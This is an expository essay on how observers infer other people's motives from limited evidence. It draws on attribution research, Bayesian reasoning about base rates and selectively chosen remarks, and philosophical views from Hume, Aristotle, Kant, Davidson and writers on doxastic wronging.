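# Inferring a person's motives from limited evidence of their behaviour

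## What a motive is and what an observer has to go on

People explain one another's behaviour by what they think the other person wants. Jurors do this, as do voters who hear a politician make one remark and anyone who gets a curt email from a colleague. Psychologists call an observer's explanation of why someone acted an *attribution*, and they have run experiments on attributions since the 1960s. Philosophers have argued for much longer over whether one person can know another's mind. Lawyers need answers they can use, because some offences and many sentences depend on why the defendant acted. In most of these settings the observer has seen little of the person, perhaps a single act and a few words about it.

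A landlord turns down a foreign applicant with a decent income and gives no explanation. He may want a tenant with a longer record of paying rent, or he may be keeping the flat for his nephew. He may have disliked the applicant during their ten-minute meeting, or he may want no foreigners in the building. The applicant receives the same message in every case. The applicant and the landlord's sister may well settle on different explanations, and such disagreements are common. Spaulding, in *Do You See What I See?*, traces many of them to the social categories in which observers place people and to the observers' own goals in the encounter.

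### Act, outcome, intention, motive, character

Psychologists who study moral judgement keep five things apart in a case like this.

| | Question | The landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Act | What did he do? | Sent a message refusing the applicant |
| Outcome | What came of it? | The applicant is still looking for a flat |
| Intention | Did he mean to do it? | He meant to refuse this person |
| Motive | What did he want? | The flat free for his nephew, say |
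| Character | What sort of person is he? | Devoted to his family, or a bigot |

Anyone can see or check the act and the outcome. The other three are inferences.

An intention is the plan to do a particular act. If the landlord had clicked on the wrong name, he would have refused the applicant without intending to. A motive is the outcome or state that a person wants and acts to bring about, and very different motives can lead to the same intention. In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) illustrates the difference with an English murder case, *Inglis*. A man fell from an ambulance, suffered severe head injuries and went into a coma, and his mother injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. The court held that this was murder because she intended to kill him. Her motive was to end what she took to be his suffering, and it had no bearing on the conviction. As Güver reads the court's reasoning,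 a wish to be rid of him would have made no difference either.

Some philosophers would object to defining a motive by what the person wants to bring about. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argued that "motive" is a wider notion than "intention" and that some motives concern the past. A man who kills because the victim killed his brother acts from revenge, and that explanation refers to a past event and no future goal. She called other motives, such as friendship, interpretative because they place the act in a certain light. Güver replies that any emotion that can serve as a motive contains a desire. Someone who kills out of compassion, for example, kills because they want the suffering to stop. Emotions that simply burst out, as when someone shrieks at a face in the window, supply no motive. Translating motives into desires seems good enough for asking whether observers get motives right.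 But it leaves out the past event, which an observer has to know about to recognise revenge and cannot learn from the killing alone.

One desire often serves another, so an account of motives also has to say where to stop. A landlord wants his flat free, he wants it free for his nephew, and he wants his nephew nearby because his sister worries. Güver proposes stopping at the furthest desire that still guides what the person is doing, the one whose satisfaction would complete the action. Happiness may be everyone's final desire, but it guides very little of what people do. On this view, motives can change quickly. Suppose a woman in an ice-cream queue reaches into her bag for her wallet, can't find it, and panics. From then on her aim is to find the wallet, and she has forgotten the ice cream. Her motive has changed, but a bystander sees her still searching her bag.

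A person can also have more than one motive for an act. Güver quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought "complexity of motive the rule rather than the exception". The landlord may want the flat for his nephew and also be glad of the excuse to refuse a foreigner. An observer who names either motive is partly right, so a test that allows only one correct answer per act will score some people wrongly.

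### Passing motives and lasting antipathies

Suppose the landlord did refuse out of hostility. Something the applicant said may have annoyed him, or he may have disliked people of the applicant's nationality for thirty years. The second would be an *antipathy*, a lasting hostile attitude to a person or group. A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to want, feel or act in a certain way, and character traits are one kind.

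Research on hatred makes a similar distinction. *Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018) argues that people feel anger about something a person did and want that person to behave differently, and that their anger subsides if the behaviour changes. They feel hate because of what they believe a person or group *is*. They want to remove or destroy the target, socially if not physically, and their hate does not necessarily weaken if the target behaves better. The paper also argues that hate can be either a short, intense emotion after a dramatic event or an enduring sentiment. When Halperin interviewed people about their own experience of hatred, more than half described something ongoing and the rest described a particular episode.

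Different motives can produce much the same behaviour, which makes them hard for an observer to tell apart. People may insult someone because they are angry, because they want to impress their friends, or because they have loathed that person's group since childhood. One insult is fair evidence of a hostile motive at that moment, but weaker evidence of antipathy, because antipathy lasts over time.

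Observers seem to respect this difference, up to a point. Malle and Holbrook (2012), in *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?*, had 36 students read one-sentence descriptions of behaviour. After each sentence, a prompt asked whether the behaviour had revealed, for example, the actor's goal, thoughts or personality. The students reported a goal 82 per cent of the time, a thought 69 per cent and a personality trait 46 per cent, and they took longest over the traits. They reported a trait 70 per cent of the time for sentences that earlier researchers had picked because they suggest one, but 36 per cent of the time for ordinary behaviour. Almost all the acts were deliberate and the prompts invited inferences, so people might make fewer inferences on their own. The experiment also measured how readily the students made inferences, not how accurately, since the sentences described nobody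 in particular and had no correct answer.

### What the inference is for

One reason to look for a motive is that it helps to predict what a person will do next, including in situations the observer has never seen them face. Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, tested this on 127 people aged 10 to 20. The participants watched four players in turn, each through 16 rounds of games in which a player could share coins or keep them, and guessed each choice in advance. The payoffs changed from round to round, so simply remembering that a player was "nice" did not help much. The experimenters had programmed two of the players to follow a familiar human motive, greed or aversion to risk, and the participants predicted about 74 per cent of those choices. A computational model in which participants inferred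 underlying motives fitted their guesses better than models in which they learned only how a player behaved in general or in each type of game. (Vigil-Escalera and colleagues define motives as stable preferences and traits. In the vocabulary above, those are dispositions.)

People also want to know whom to trust and whom to blame. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) describes blame as drawing on judgements about who acted, whether they acted intentionally and what they were obliged to do. Theorists disagree about whether observers work out the person's state of mind before assigning blame, or assign blame first and infer the state of mind afterwards. If observers blame first even some of the time, a confident opinion about a wrongdoer's motive may owe more to the observer's disapproval than to anything the wrongdoer did.

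### Limited evidence and reliable inference

Limited evidence means one act, a short clip or a few remarks, rather than years of acquaintance or many letters. The observer may also know something of the circumstances or hear the person's own explanation, and brings general beliefs about what people tend to want. Circumstances need particular care because they can include *situational pressure*, which is anything that makes an act more or less likely whoever is acting. For example, a landlord with one flat and forty applicants must refuse thirty-nine people, whatever he thinks of them.

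An inference is reliable if the people who draw it are right often enough for the purpose at hand, and if their confidence matches how often they are right. Somebody who is always 90 per cent sure but right only 60 per cent of the time is overconfident. Being 60 per cent sure would match their accuracy, but that accuracy, though it might do for deciding whether to lend a colleague money, would be a poor basis for sacking him. Accuracy should also be compared with what guessing would achieve. In the coin games each player cooperated in exactly half the rounds, so tossing a coin would have scored 50 per cent. The participants averaged 58.5 per cent over all four players, which is slightly better than chance.

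### The problem of the criterion

Nobody can observe a motive, so every claim about how accurately people judge motives depends on a *criterion*, an independent measure of the truth against which researchers check a judgement. Judgements of personality have the same problem. According to *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, psychologists largely stopped studying accuracy between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s, mainly because checking a judgement seemed to mean setting one person's opinion against another's. The chapter recommends collecting several imperfect criteria and seeing whether they converge. For personality, the main two are agreement between judges and success in predicting behaviour.

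Neither agreement between judges nor prediction of behaviour transfers easily to motives. Judges can agree because they share a stereotype. In one study the chapter describes, people who watched a stranger on video for five minutes agreed with one another almost as well as people who watched for thirty, but the longer viewing brought their descriptions closer to the stranger's own. Prediction works for lasting traits, so a conscientious student should keep turning up on time. But if the landlord wanted the flat for his nephew on one occasion in March, there may be no later behaviour to predict.

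That leaves asking the person. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, an article on accuracy in reading other people, explains that this is nearly unavoidable for passing thoughts and feelings, because only the person who had them can report them, whereas a trait can also be checked against friends' reports or other measures. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, a study that used mock job interviews, discusses two standard objections, that people may lie about their states of mind and that they may not know them. Its participants had little reason to lie, because they wanted useful feedback and only the researchers would see their reports. People have more reason to hide discreditable motives. Fischer and colleagues recount that Halperin asked 40 Israelis to recall an event in which they had felt hatred. All 40 said they had never felt it, and some went on to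 describe wanting to bomb a large Palestinian city. Our landlord, asked why he refused the applicant, has good reason to mention the nephew. A separate body of experiments tests how well people know their own motives when they are trying to be honest.

Researchers have found partial ways round this. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) describes a smartphone app whose users watch a short video of a stranger and then guess how that stranger answered five questions. For most questions, the stranger's own answer counts as the truth. Others are trivia questions, where users predict whether the stranger answered correctly, which does not depend on the stranger's honesty. Vigil-Escalera and colleagues had an even firmer criterion because they wrote the players' motives themselves. But a rule for keeping or sharing coins is a minimal motive,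 and knowing a trivia answer is not a motive, so in these studies, the firmer the criterion, the less what people judge resembles what the applicant wants to know about the landlord.

### Combining an act with what was already likely

Even an observer with no doubts about the criterion would have to decide how much one act should change their mind. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, and it needs two quantities. The *base rate* is how common a motive or trait is among the people in question before anyone considers the act. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the act is if the person has the motive than if they do not. Bayes' rule combines them. Writing M for the motive and A for the act, with P(A | M) meaning the probability of the act given the motive:

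P(M | A) / P(not M | A) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(A | M) / P(A | not M)]

The odds that a person has the motive, once the act is known, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand come from the base rate, adjusted for anything else the observer knows about the person. An act's *diagnosticity*, meaning how much an observer can learn from it about the person, depends on how far its likelihood ratio is from one. If forty people apply for one flat, a hostile landlord and a fair one would each almost certainly refuse any given applicant, so the ratio is close to one and an observer learns almost nothing from a refusal. If the flat has stood empty for months and nobody else has applied, a refusal is much harder to explain without some particular reason, though hostility is only one possible reason.

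Expectations about which motives are common strongly influence the motives people infer. In the coin games, the two remaining players followed the exact reverse of greed and of risk aversion, patterns that hardly anyone would show. Participants correctly predicted only about 42 per cent of these players' choices, which is below chance. Apparently they kept expecting the players to have ordinary motives.

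*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) examines how observers can infer opposite motives from the same punishment. It starts from the campus protests of spring 2024, when a university's suspension of protesters led some onlookers to conclude that its leaders were enforcing fair rules and others that they were biased against the students' cause. In the first experiment, 358 participants read about invented societies in which an authority caught somebody doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and chose whether to punish it. If the story had presented the act as wrong, participants took a punishing authority to care about justice. If it had presented the act as harmless, the same punishment made the authority seem less concerned with justice and more biased against the culprit. A model based on Bayes' rule closely reproduced these shifts. The model uses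 the observers' own beliefs, which Radkani and colleagues stress need not be true. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same suspension and reach opposite views of the leaders' motives, and nothing in the suspension itself would show who is right.

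## Philosophical arguments about knowing another person's motive

The onlookers who disagreed about the suspended protesters started from different beliefs about what university leaders tend to want. Philosophers have asked where such beliefs come from and whether anyone is entitled to hold them.

### Learning motives from experience

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people learn about motives in the same way as they learn what fire does to paper. *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a chapter of his first *Enquiry* (1748), describes how someone who has dealt with many people comes to know which motives tend to go with which actions, expressions and gestures. That person can then infer a likely motive from a new action, and the motive helps to explain further actions.

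Hume was not much troubled by people acting out of character, because he thought such acts often had hidden causes. A usually obliging man may answer peevishly because he has toothache. Similarly, when a clock stops, a peasant says only that clocks do that, whereas a clockmaker looks for the grain of dust. Hume thought that someone who knew every detail of a person's character and situation could often explain even their most surprising acts, though he conceded that some acts baffle everybody, including the person who did them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that when experience points both ways, an observer weighs the contrary cases against each other and keeps only as much confidence as the balance supports, which is roughly what Bayes' rule does with numbers.

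Hume's most convincing examples are predictions of what people will do. A prisoner with no money for bribes works on the walls and bars of his cell, because he expects stone and iron to give way before his gaoler does. The prisoner is surely right about the gaoler. But a conscientious gaoler would refuse to let him out, and so would one who feared for his job or one who enjoyed keeping people locked up. Because all of them would refuse, the refusal is easy to predict but doesn't show which of these motives the gaoler has.

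Another difficulty is that an observer can learn from experience that two things go together only by observing both, and nobody observes another person's motive. Hume relies here on the similarity of human minds. He writes that feelings pass between people as motion passes between strings wound to the same tension, so that someone who sees the signs of a passion in a voice or gesture immediately forms an idea of it. The observer has then seen motive and act together only in their own case. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the same step in the case of pain, asking how anyone could generalise so irresponsibly from a single instance. Other people's accounts of themselves add more cases, and wrong predictions can correct the generalisation. But both the observer's own case and other people's accounts depend on people knowing why they act.

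### Acts as signs of character

Hume also argues in the *Treatise* that people who praise an act are praising the motive behind it. They cannot look into the mind directly, so they treat the act as an outward sign. They blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of affection. They would withdraw the blame if they learned that his affection was strong but something they didn't know about had prevented him from acting on it. They blame hasty wrongs less than planned ones, and they forgive a person who has repented and reformed, because the old crime is no longer evidence of his character.

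Actions can be misleading signs of motive. Hume points out that a man who feels no gratitude may still do grateful things from a sense of duty, either to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. His benefactor could not tell from a letter of thanks whether he felt grateful.

The longer a motive must last to justify blame, the more an observer has to establish before blaming someone. Hume's *Treatise* traces virtue and vice to "durable principles of the mind" and rules out considering any single action on its own. Scholars have usually taken these principles to be character traits. If so, someone who hears one insult cannot condemn the speaker without also inferring a lasting trait, and one insult is weak evidence of that.

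Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and "Durable Principles of the Mind"*, argues, against the usual reading, that Hume thought a single passing desire could be a vice. When Hume lists what is morally relevant in a wilful murder, he mentions passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no trait. Chamberlain also points to Hume's argument against people who thought that human actions have no causes, which was that nobody could be responsible for an act unless it came from something durable in the person. If Hume had meant a trait, they could have answered that a momentary desire caused the act, and his argument would have failed. So Chamberlain takes a durable principle to be the run of connected thoughts and feelings around an act, which may last only minutes. If Jean hurts David on purpose, David can infer that she wanted to hurt him, that she felt contempt beforehand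 and that some of it remains, which is enough to connect the injury with her mind.

Chamberlain's reading better explains crimes of passion, since people condemn a mild man who kills in a rage. It fits less well with Hume's remark that the principles "extend over the whole conduct". If the reading is correct, an observer can blame someone on evidence of a hostile motive, without having to show an antipathy.

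### Aristotle and the single generous act

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that to act virtuously, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. A person can therefore do a just act, one that a just person would do, without being just. A man who returns a deposit only because he is frightened does what justice requires "in an incidental way".

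Aristotle also distinguishes doing wrong from being a wrongdoer. In Book 5 of the *Ethics*, he says that a man may have stolen and not be a thief. He grades injuries by how they came about. An injury is a misfortune if nobody could reasonably have expected it, and a mistake if the person should have expected it but acted without vice. Someone who injures another knowingly but without deliberating, for instance in anger, commits an unjust act without being an unjust person. Only someone who injures another by choice, after deliberating, is unjust and vicious.

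Aristotle allows one wrong to reveal a character, provided that the person chose it after deliberating. Observers can often find evidence of deliberation, such as a purchase made the week before, more easily than evidence of a lifelong disposition. But evidence of deliberation does not show what the motive was. The mother in the *Inglis* case had evidently thought about what she was doing, and she wanted to end her son's suffering.

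The contemporary philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that Aristotle's requirement of a settled character does not match how people talk. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, describe his examples in order to answer them. When someone gives a homeless person $20, apparently out of concern, a companion says, "That was generous of you," without adding that it was generous only if it came from a stable disposition to give in similar circumstances. A military committee would not refuse a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades just because he might have been acting out of character. Yet nobody would take one gift as adequate evidence of a generous character. Hurka concludes that people judge whether an act is generous by its motive at the time, not by the person's character.

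Luvisotto and Roessler reply by imagining that the committee awards the medal but puts on record that it is making no comment on whether the soldier was brave. This would be about as odd as withholding the medal. They think that both intuitions are sound, and that the two seem to conflict only if a character trait has to be permanent and show itself in every situation. They prefer Montaigne's picture of people as patchwork, in which a man may charge bravely into battle and later break down over a lawsuit. On this view, one generous act shows that a person has some generosity, or "can be" generous. Studies that follow people across many situations would be needed to find out whether traits are this patchy.

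They defend the inference from act to character by weakening its conclusion to "she can be generous". That is true of nearly everybody, so it gives a colleague little help in deciding whether to ask her for a loan. Hurka's examples are limited in a different way, because they stipulate the motive. His giver acts from apparent concern, and another of his characters kicks a dog from an "evident" desire to hurt it. Real observers have to work out the motive first, and what they know of the person's character may help. Luvisotto and Roessler imagine seeing the dog-kicker and knowing that he has no trace of viciousness. Most people would then wonder whether the dog had threatened him before they called the kick vicious.

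They also borrow a puzzle from Thomas Nagel. A person accepts a job for its higher salary despite its heavier teaching load. The teaching load would have explained declining equally well, so citing the salary does not show why the person accepted rather than declined. Knowing that the person is a little greedy helps, but someone who has seen only the acceptance cannot know this, because the evidence of greed has to come from other occasions.

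### Kant on hidden motives

Immanuel Kant doubted that people know their own motives, let alone each other's. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he claims that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone acted purely out of duty. A person who has made a great sacrifice may search their own mind and find no motive except duty that could explain it, yet a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. Kant adds that people like to credit themselves with noble motives, and that even the most strenuous self-examination cannot fully uncover their hidden ones.

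Kant's interpreters disagree about how much this rules out. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, finds two claims in it, that introspection cannot reach the ultimate ground of a person's choices and that people deceive themselves about how pure their motives are. Ware considers self-deception the greater danger. Someone who gave up introspection and judged themselves by their conduct, as Kant sometimes suggests, would still have to interpret that conduct, and would have a stake in the result. On Ware's account, a person can still know whether they have examined themselves with due care.

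Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, rejects the strong claim that people can never know they are acting from duty. Berg argues that for Kant, acting from duty means being conscious that the moral law is determining one's will, so the idea would make no sense if such knowledge were impossible. Halper (2023), in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, answers that a person can have a principle clearly in mind while acting and still not know that it produced the act. Respect for the law may only have been present at the time. This seems right, and it applies well beyond Kant. A landlord may be thinking fondly of his nephew as he types a refusal, even if the nephew is not his reason for refusing.

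Halper proposes a narrower limit. Every version of the claim he has found in Kant concerns knowing that one acted from moral principle, and none concerns knowing that one failed to. On his reading, people can discover their bad motives but can never confirm their good ones. This would give an observer more reason to believe someone who confesses to spite than someone who claims to have acted from duty. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps the runaway slave Jim and believes that he is doing wrong out of weakness. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck is really responding to Jim as a fellow human being, so his motive is better than he thinks.

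The two readings of Kant have different consequences for observers. If the grounds of action are unknowable in principle, a bystander can know them no better than the person who acted. If the problem is self-flattery, bystanders may sometimes judge better because they have no stake in the landlord's good opinion of himself, although they have biases of their own. Neither reading shows that judgements of motive are unreliable in the sense used here, because Kant denies complete certainty, and an observer can be right nine times in ten without it.

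### Having a reason and acting for it

*Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, describes a general form of the gap that Halper finds in Kant. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Our landlord may want the flat for his nephew and also want no foreigners in the building. Either desire would make sense of his refusal. Even an applicant who knew for certain that the landlord had both desires would not know why he refused.

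Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the act. On this view, finding a person's motive means finding which of their reasons caused what they did. The view has problems, some of which Davidson pointed out himself. In *Freedom to Act* (1973) he imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber realises that he could let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire caused the other man's fall, but he did not drop him for that reason, or even intentionally. The desire therefore has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

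An observer could ask whether the landlord would still have refused if he had had no nephew. If he would have accepted, the nephew mattered. But each desire may have been strong enough to produce the refusal without the other, and then removing either one would not change the outcome. In any case, the evidence for such a test comes from other occasions, such as how he treated foreign applicants before his nephew moved to the city.

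Hume had a more practical approach to the same situation. On Sandis's (2019) reading in *The Soft Science*, an observer faced with several possible motives should ask which would be in character for the person, judging by regularities in their past behaviour. This is good advice for someone who knows the person well. But it always favours the usual motive, so it will misread a miser's one act of kindness, and a stranger can't use it without knowing the person's past behaviour.

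### Why charity tells us more about beliefs than motives

Davidson's *principle of charity* seems to offer more. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considers an interpreter who has to understand people whose language she does not know at all. She can notice that they accept the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. But people accept a sentence because of both what it means and what they believe, so she cannot work out the meaning without assuming something about their beliefs. Under the principle of charity, she assumes that the speakers are, by her own standards, mostly right about their surroundings, and works out the meanings on that basis.

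Davidson gives an everyday example of the principle of charity in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A ketch and a yawl are similar two-masted sailing boats. A friend with good eyesight and a clear view sees a ketch go by and admires the handsome "yawl". The friend may have made a mistake about the boat, but it is more plausible that he uses the word differently. In discussions of argument, charity is instead the advice to answer an opponent's best case. People can ignore that advice, but Davidson thinks interpretation would be impossible without his principle, since an interpreter could not connect speakers' words with the world if the speakers were wrong about nearly everything.

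The principle of charity works for beliefs because the interpreter and the speaker share a world. She can see whether it is raining, so she has an independent check on what a speaker probably believes about the rain. Desires have no comparable check, since two people in the same room may want opposite things without either being mistaken about anything in it. Davidson did extend charity to values, writing in *Mental Events* (1970) that interpreters look for a theory on which the other person is consistent, believes truths and loves the good, all in the interpreter's own judgment. But this requirement applies to a person's outlook as a whole, so it allows for many particular vices, just as charity about beliefs allows for many particular errors.

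So the principle of charity does not settle what the landlord's motive was. He would have much the same true beliefs about his flat, its rent and the applicant's passport whether he was making room for his nephew or keeping out foreigners, and either desire is consistent with what he did. An interpreter who insisted on the good motive would be assuming that other people want what she thinks they should want.

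### Can a belief about someone wrong them?

Some philosophers think that an observer owes the landlord some charity for moral reasons. Rima Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019), argues that people have duties to one another in what they believe as well as in what they do. *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), by Basu and Mark Schroeder, gives the example of a man who has struggled with alcohol and has been sober for eight months. He goes to a reception and is proud of not drinking, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he comes home, his wife smells the wine, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder hold that she has wronged him by believing this, before she says or does anything about it. It would be natural for him to feel hurt by the belief, and for her to apologise for it.

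Others have argued that friends owe each other something similar. In *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), Sarah Stroud argues that part of being a good friend is responding differently to a story that reflects badly on your friend. You look harder for flaws in the story and for innocent explanations, and you draw milder conclusions about your friend's character even if the story is true. Stroud thinks friendship may therefore conflict with ordinary standards of belief. Simon Keller had made a similar case in *Friendship and Belief* (2004), with the example of a man whose friend is about to read her poetry in public. Keller thinks a good friend would expect to like the poems, even if a neutral listener with the same information would expect them to be poor.

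The main objection is that only evidence bears on what to believe. A suspicion is no less likely to be true because it hurts someone. People also cannot believe things at will. Someone looking at a clear sky could not believe that it was raining, even if offered a large sum to do so, and a moral reason seems no more able than money to produce the belief. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee defend this kind of position in *Evidentialism* (1985), arguing that whether a belief is justified depends entirely on the believer's evidence.

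In a reply that accommodates most of this objection, Basu and Schroeder suggest that moral considerations affect how much evidence a person needs before believing something, while the evidence still determines which way the belief should go. On this view, called *moral encroachment*, the smell of wine may be enough evidence to believe that a stranger has had a drink, but not enough to believe it of a recovering alcoholic who trusts you. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), doubts that the extra requirement is needed, because beliefs of this kind tend to be poorly supported by ordinary standards. A smell on a sleeve has several common explanations, which the wife has overlooked.

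Gardiner's diagnosis seems to fit the recovering alcoholic, and it fits much of what friends do for one another. Years of acquaintance are evidence. Hume was sure that an honest and wealthy friend would not stab him for his silver inkstand, and he based that confidence on experience rather than loyalty. Partiality goes beyond the evidence when a friend looks for innocent explanations and stops as soon as they find one. A stranger judging the landlord could look just as hard for innocent explanations without going beyond the evidence, if they looked equally hard for guilty ones.

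## What probability theory says one act can show

Even an observer who looks equally hard for innocent and guilty explanations needs numbers to use Bayes' rule. For most acts, nobody has measured the base rate or the likelihood ratio, so the example below uses invented figures. The calculation still shows which facts about a situation make a large difference and which make almost none.

### One remark, then another

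Suppose that 5 per cent of people have an antipathy towards some group, and that a guest at a dinner with colleagues makes a disparaging remark about it. In that setting, 30 per cent of people with the antipathy would make the remark. So would 5 per cent of everybody else, perhaps because they are repeating a joke or trying to fit in.

Among 10,000 guests, 500 have the antipathy, and 150 of those make the remark. Of the other 9,500, 475 make it. So 150 of the 625 guests who make the remark, or 24 per cent, have the antipathy. In Bayes' rule, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 30/5, or six, which raises the odds of antipathy from 1:19 to 6:19. The antipathy is now almost five times as probable as before, but the guest still probably doesn't have it.

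The answer depends on the base rate as much as on the remark. If half of all guests had the antipathy, the same remark would raise the probability to 86 per cent. If only one guest in a hundred had it, the remark would raise it to just under 6 per cent.

If the guest makes the remark again at another dinner, and the second remark is independent of the first, the observer multiplies the odds by six again. This makes them 36 to 19, a probability of about 65 per cent. A third independent remark would raise it to 92 per cent. Dinners at which he makes no such remark also count as evidence. On any one evening, 70 per cent of hostile guests and 95 per cent of the others would keep quiet, so a quiet evening would lower the initial probability from 5 per cent to 3.7. Each reduction is small, but most evenings are quiet, so the reductions add up.

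A likelihood ratio of six holds only in these circumstances. People who know that others are watching may hide what they want. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a study of deceptive signalling, gives the example of house buyers who feign disinterest to get a better price, and of sellers who respond by ignoring them. If hostile guests thought they might lose their jobs over the remark, perhaps only 6 per cent of them would make it, so it would be barely more common among them than among everyone else. Pressure to speak has a similar effect. When a host insists that everybody tell the joke, telling it shows very little. The same is true of an essay praising Fidel Castro when an instructor told the student to write it, as in a well-known experiment of 1967.

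### Choosing the remark afterwards

So far we have assumed that the observer happened to be at one dinner and heard whatever the guest said. But public arguments about someone's motives often begin when somebody searches years of recordings and circulates the worst moment. Suppose a critic has recordings of the guest at 100 dinners and plays us the one with the remark in it.

A person without the antipathy has a 95 per cent chance of getting through any one dinner without making the remark. Their chance of getting through all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. So about 99.4 per cent of people without the antipathy would have made the remark at least once, as would practically everyone with it, and the critic would almost certainly have had a recording to play us in either case.

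| Dinners searched | People with the antipathy who make the remark at least once | People without it who do | Likelihood ratio | Probability of antipathy once the search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 24% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 11% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.006 | 5.03% |

If a critic searched 100 dinners to find the remark, the recording raises the probability of antipathy from 5 per cent to only 5.03 per cent. The complete set of recordings would be much stronger evidence. A hostile guest would make the remark at about thirty of the 100 dinners, and anyone else at about five. If the guest made it only once, the full set would make antipathy extremely improbable, with a likelihood ratio of less than one in a trillion, even though the clip alone might look damning. Real evidence is never that strong, because the assumptions behind the calculation are never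 exactly right.

Some remarks are extreme enough to remain strong evidence even when found by such a search. Suppose that people with the antipathy would make a much more extreme remark at one dinner in 1,000, and other people at one in 100,000. The remark has a likelihood ratio of 100 if heard at a single dinner, and still about 95 if found by searching 100 dinners, because hardly anyone without the antipathy would say such a thing even once in 100 evenings. A ratio of 95 raises the probability of antipathy from 5 per cent to 83 per cent. An observer judging a circulated remark therefore needs to know how often an ordinary person would have said something as bad over the same stretch of talk. It also helps to know who did the searching, and whether they would have passed on something milder.

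Searching many people for a remark weakens the evidence less than searching many of one person's evenings. If a reporter listens to 10,000 guests for one dinner each and names one of the 625 who made the remark, that person has a 24 per cent chance of having the antipathy, the same figure as before.

### When two remarks are not independent

The jump from 24 to 65 per cent relied on the two remarks being independent, meaning that once an observer knows whether the guest has the antipathy, hearing about one dinner tells them nothing more about what he will say at another. A guest without the antipathy would then have the same 5 per cent chance of making such a remark every evening, as if he threw a twenty-sided die each time.

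People are rarely like that. Suppose instead that one in ten of the guests without the antipathy is a habitual joker who makes the remark at half of all dinners, and that the other nine never make it. On any one evening, 5 per cent of the guests without the antipathy make the remark, so the first remark again gives a 24 per cent probability of antipathy. But of the 475 people without the antipathy who made it once, about 238 will make it again, compared with 45 of the 150 people who have the antipathy. The second remark *lowers* the probability to 16 per cent, because the jokers repeat it more often than people with the antipathy do.

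Two remarks may also share a more ordinary cause, such as the guest being drunk on both evenings or sitting next to the same provocative colleague. If two witnesses describe the same remark, the second makes it more certain that he said it but adds nothing about why. Averaging over many varied occasions helps because the effects of particular evenings cancel out, but two evenings with the same friends are too similar for this to happen.

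Observers can also create a link themselves. Westra, in *Character and theory of mind*, argues that people use their beliefs about someone's lasting character to decide which beliefs and desires probably lie behind a new act. In Bayesian terms, their beliefs about character set the prior odds. This is sensible and close to what Hume recommended. But suppose an observer decides from the first remark that the guest is hostile, and so hears hostility in an ambiguous second remark. If the observer then treats the second remark as further evidence of hostility, the first remark is counted twice.

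### Inferring goals from sensible means

There are no survey data on how many hostile people make a given remark at dinner, so observers have to estimate such likelihoods another way. One way is to assume that people choose reasonably sensible means to what they want. If a colleague walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has free coffee, he probably cares about coffee, since otherwise the walk would not be worth it.

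Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have posted a letter that the observer did not notice and be hurrying to her next errand. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. *Inverse planning* goes back from the actions to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

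P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the likelihood, which we get by working out what a fairly sensible person with that goal would do in those surroundings. In the experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards one of several objects. Each step carried a small penalty, so a figure that wanted an object should take a short route to it, and a figure that passed one object on the way to another probably wanted the other. Baker and colleagues compared people's guesses with those of several such models and found that people reasoned approximately rationally, at least in mazes.

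The models allow for some carelessness. A common formula makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. Suppose office coffee is worth 1 to everybody, café coffee is worth 3 to a coffee lover and 1 to anybody else, and the walk to the café reduces the value of going there by 1. With β = 1, 73 per cent of coffee lovers and 27 per cent of the others go to the café, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. With β = 3, the figures are 95 and 5 per cent, and the ratio is 20. With β = 0, everybody chooses at random, and the walk shows nothing about anyone's tastes. An observer therefore needs some idea of how carefully the colleague chooses before using the walk to infer what he wants.

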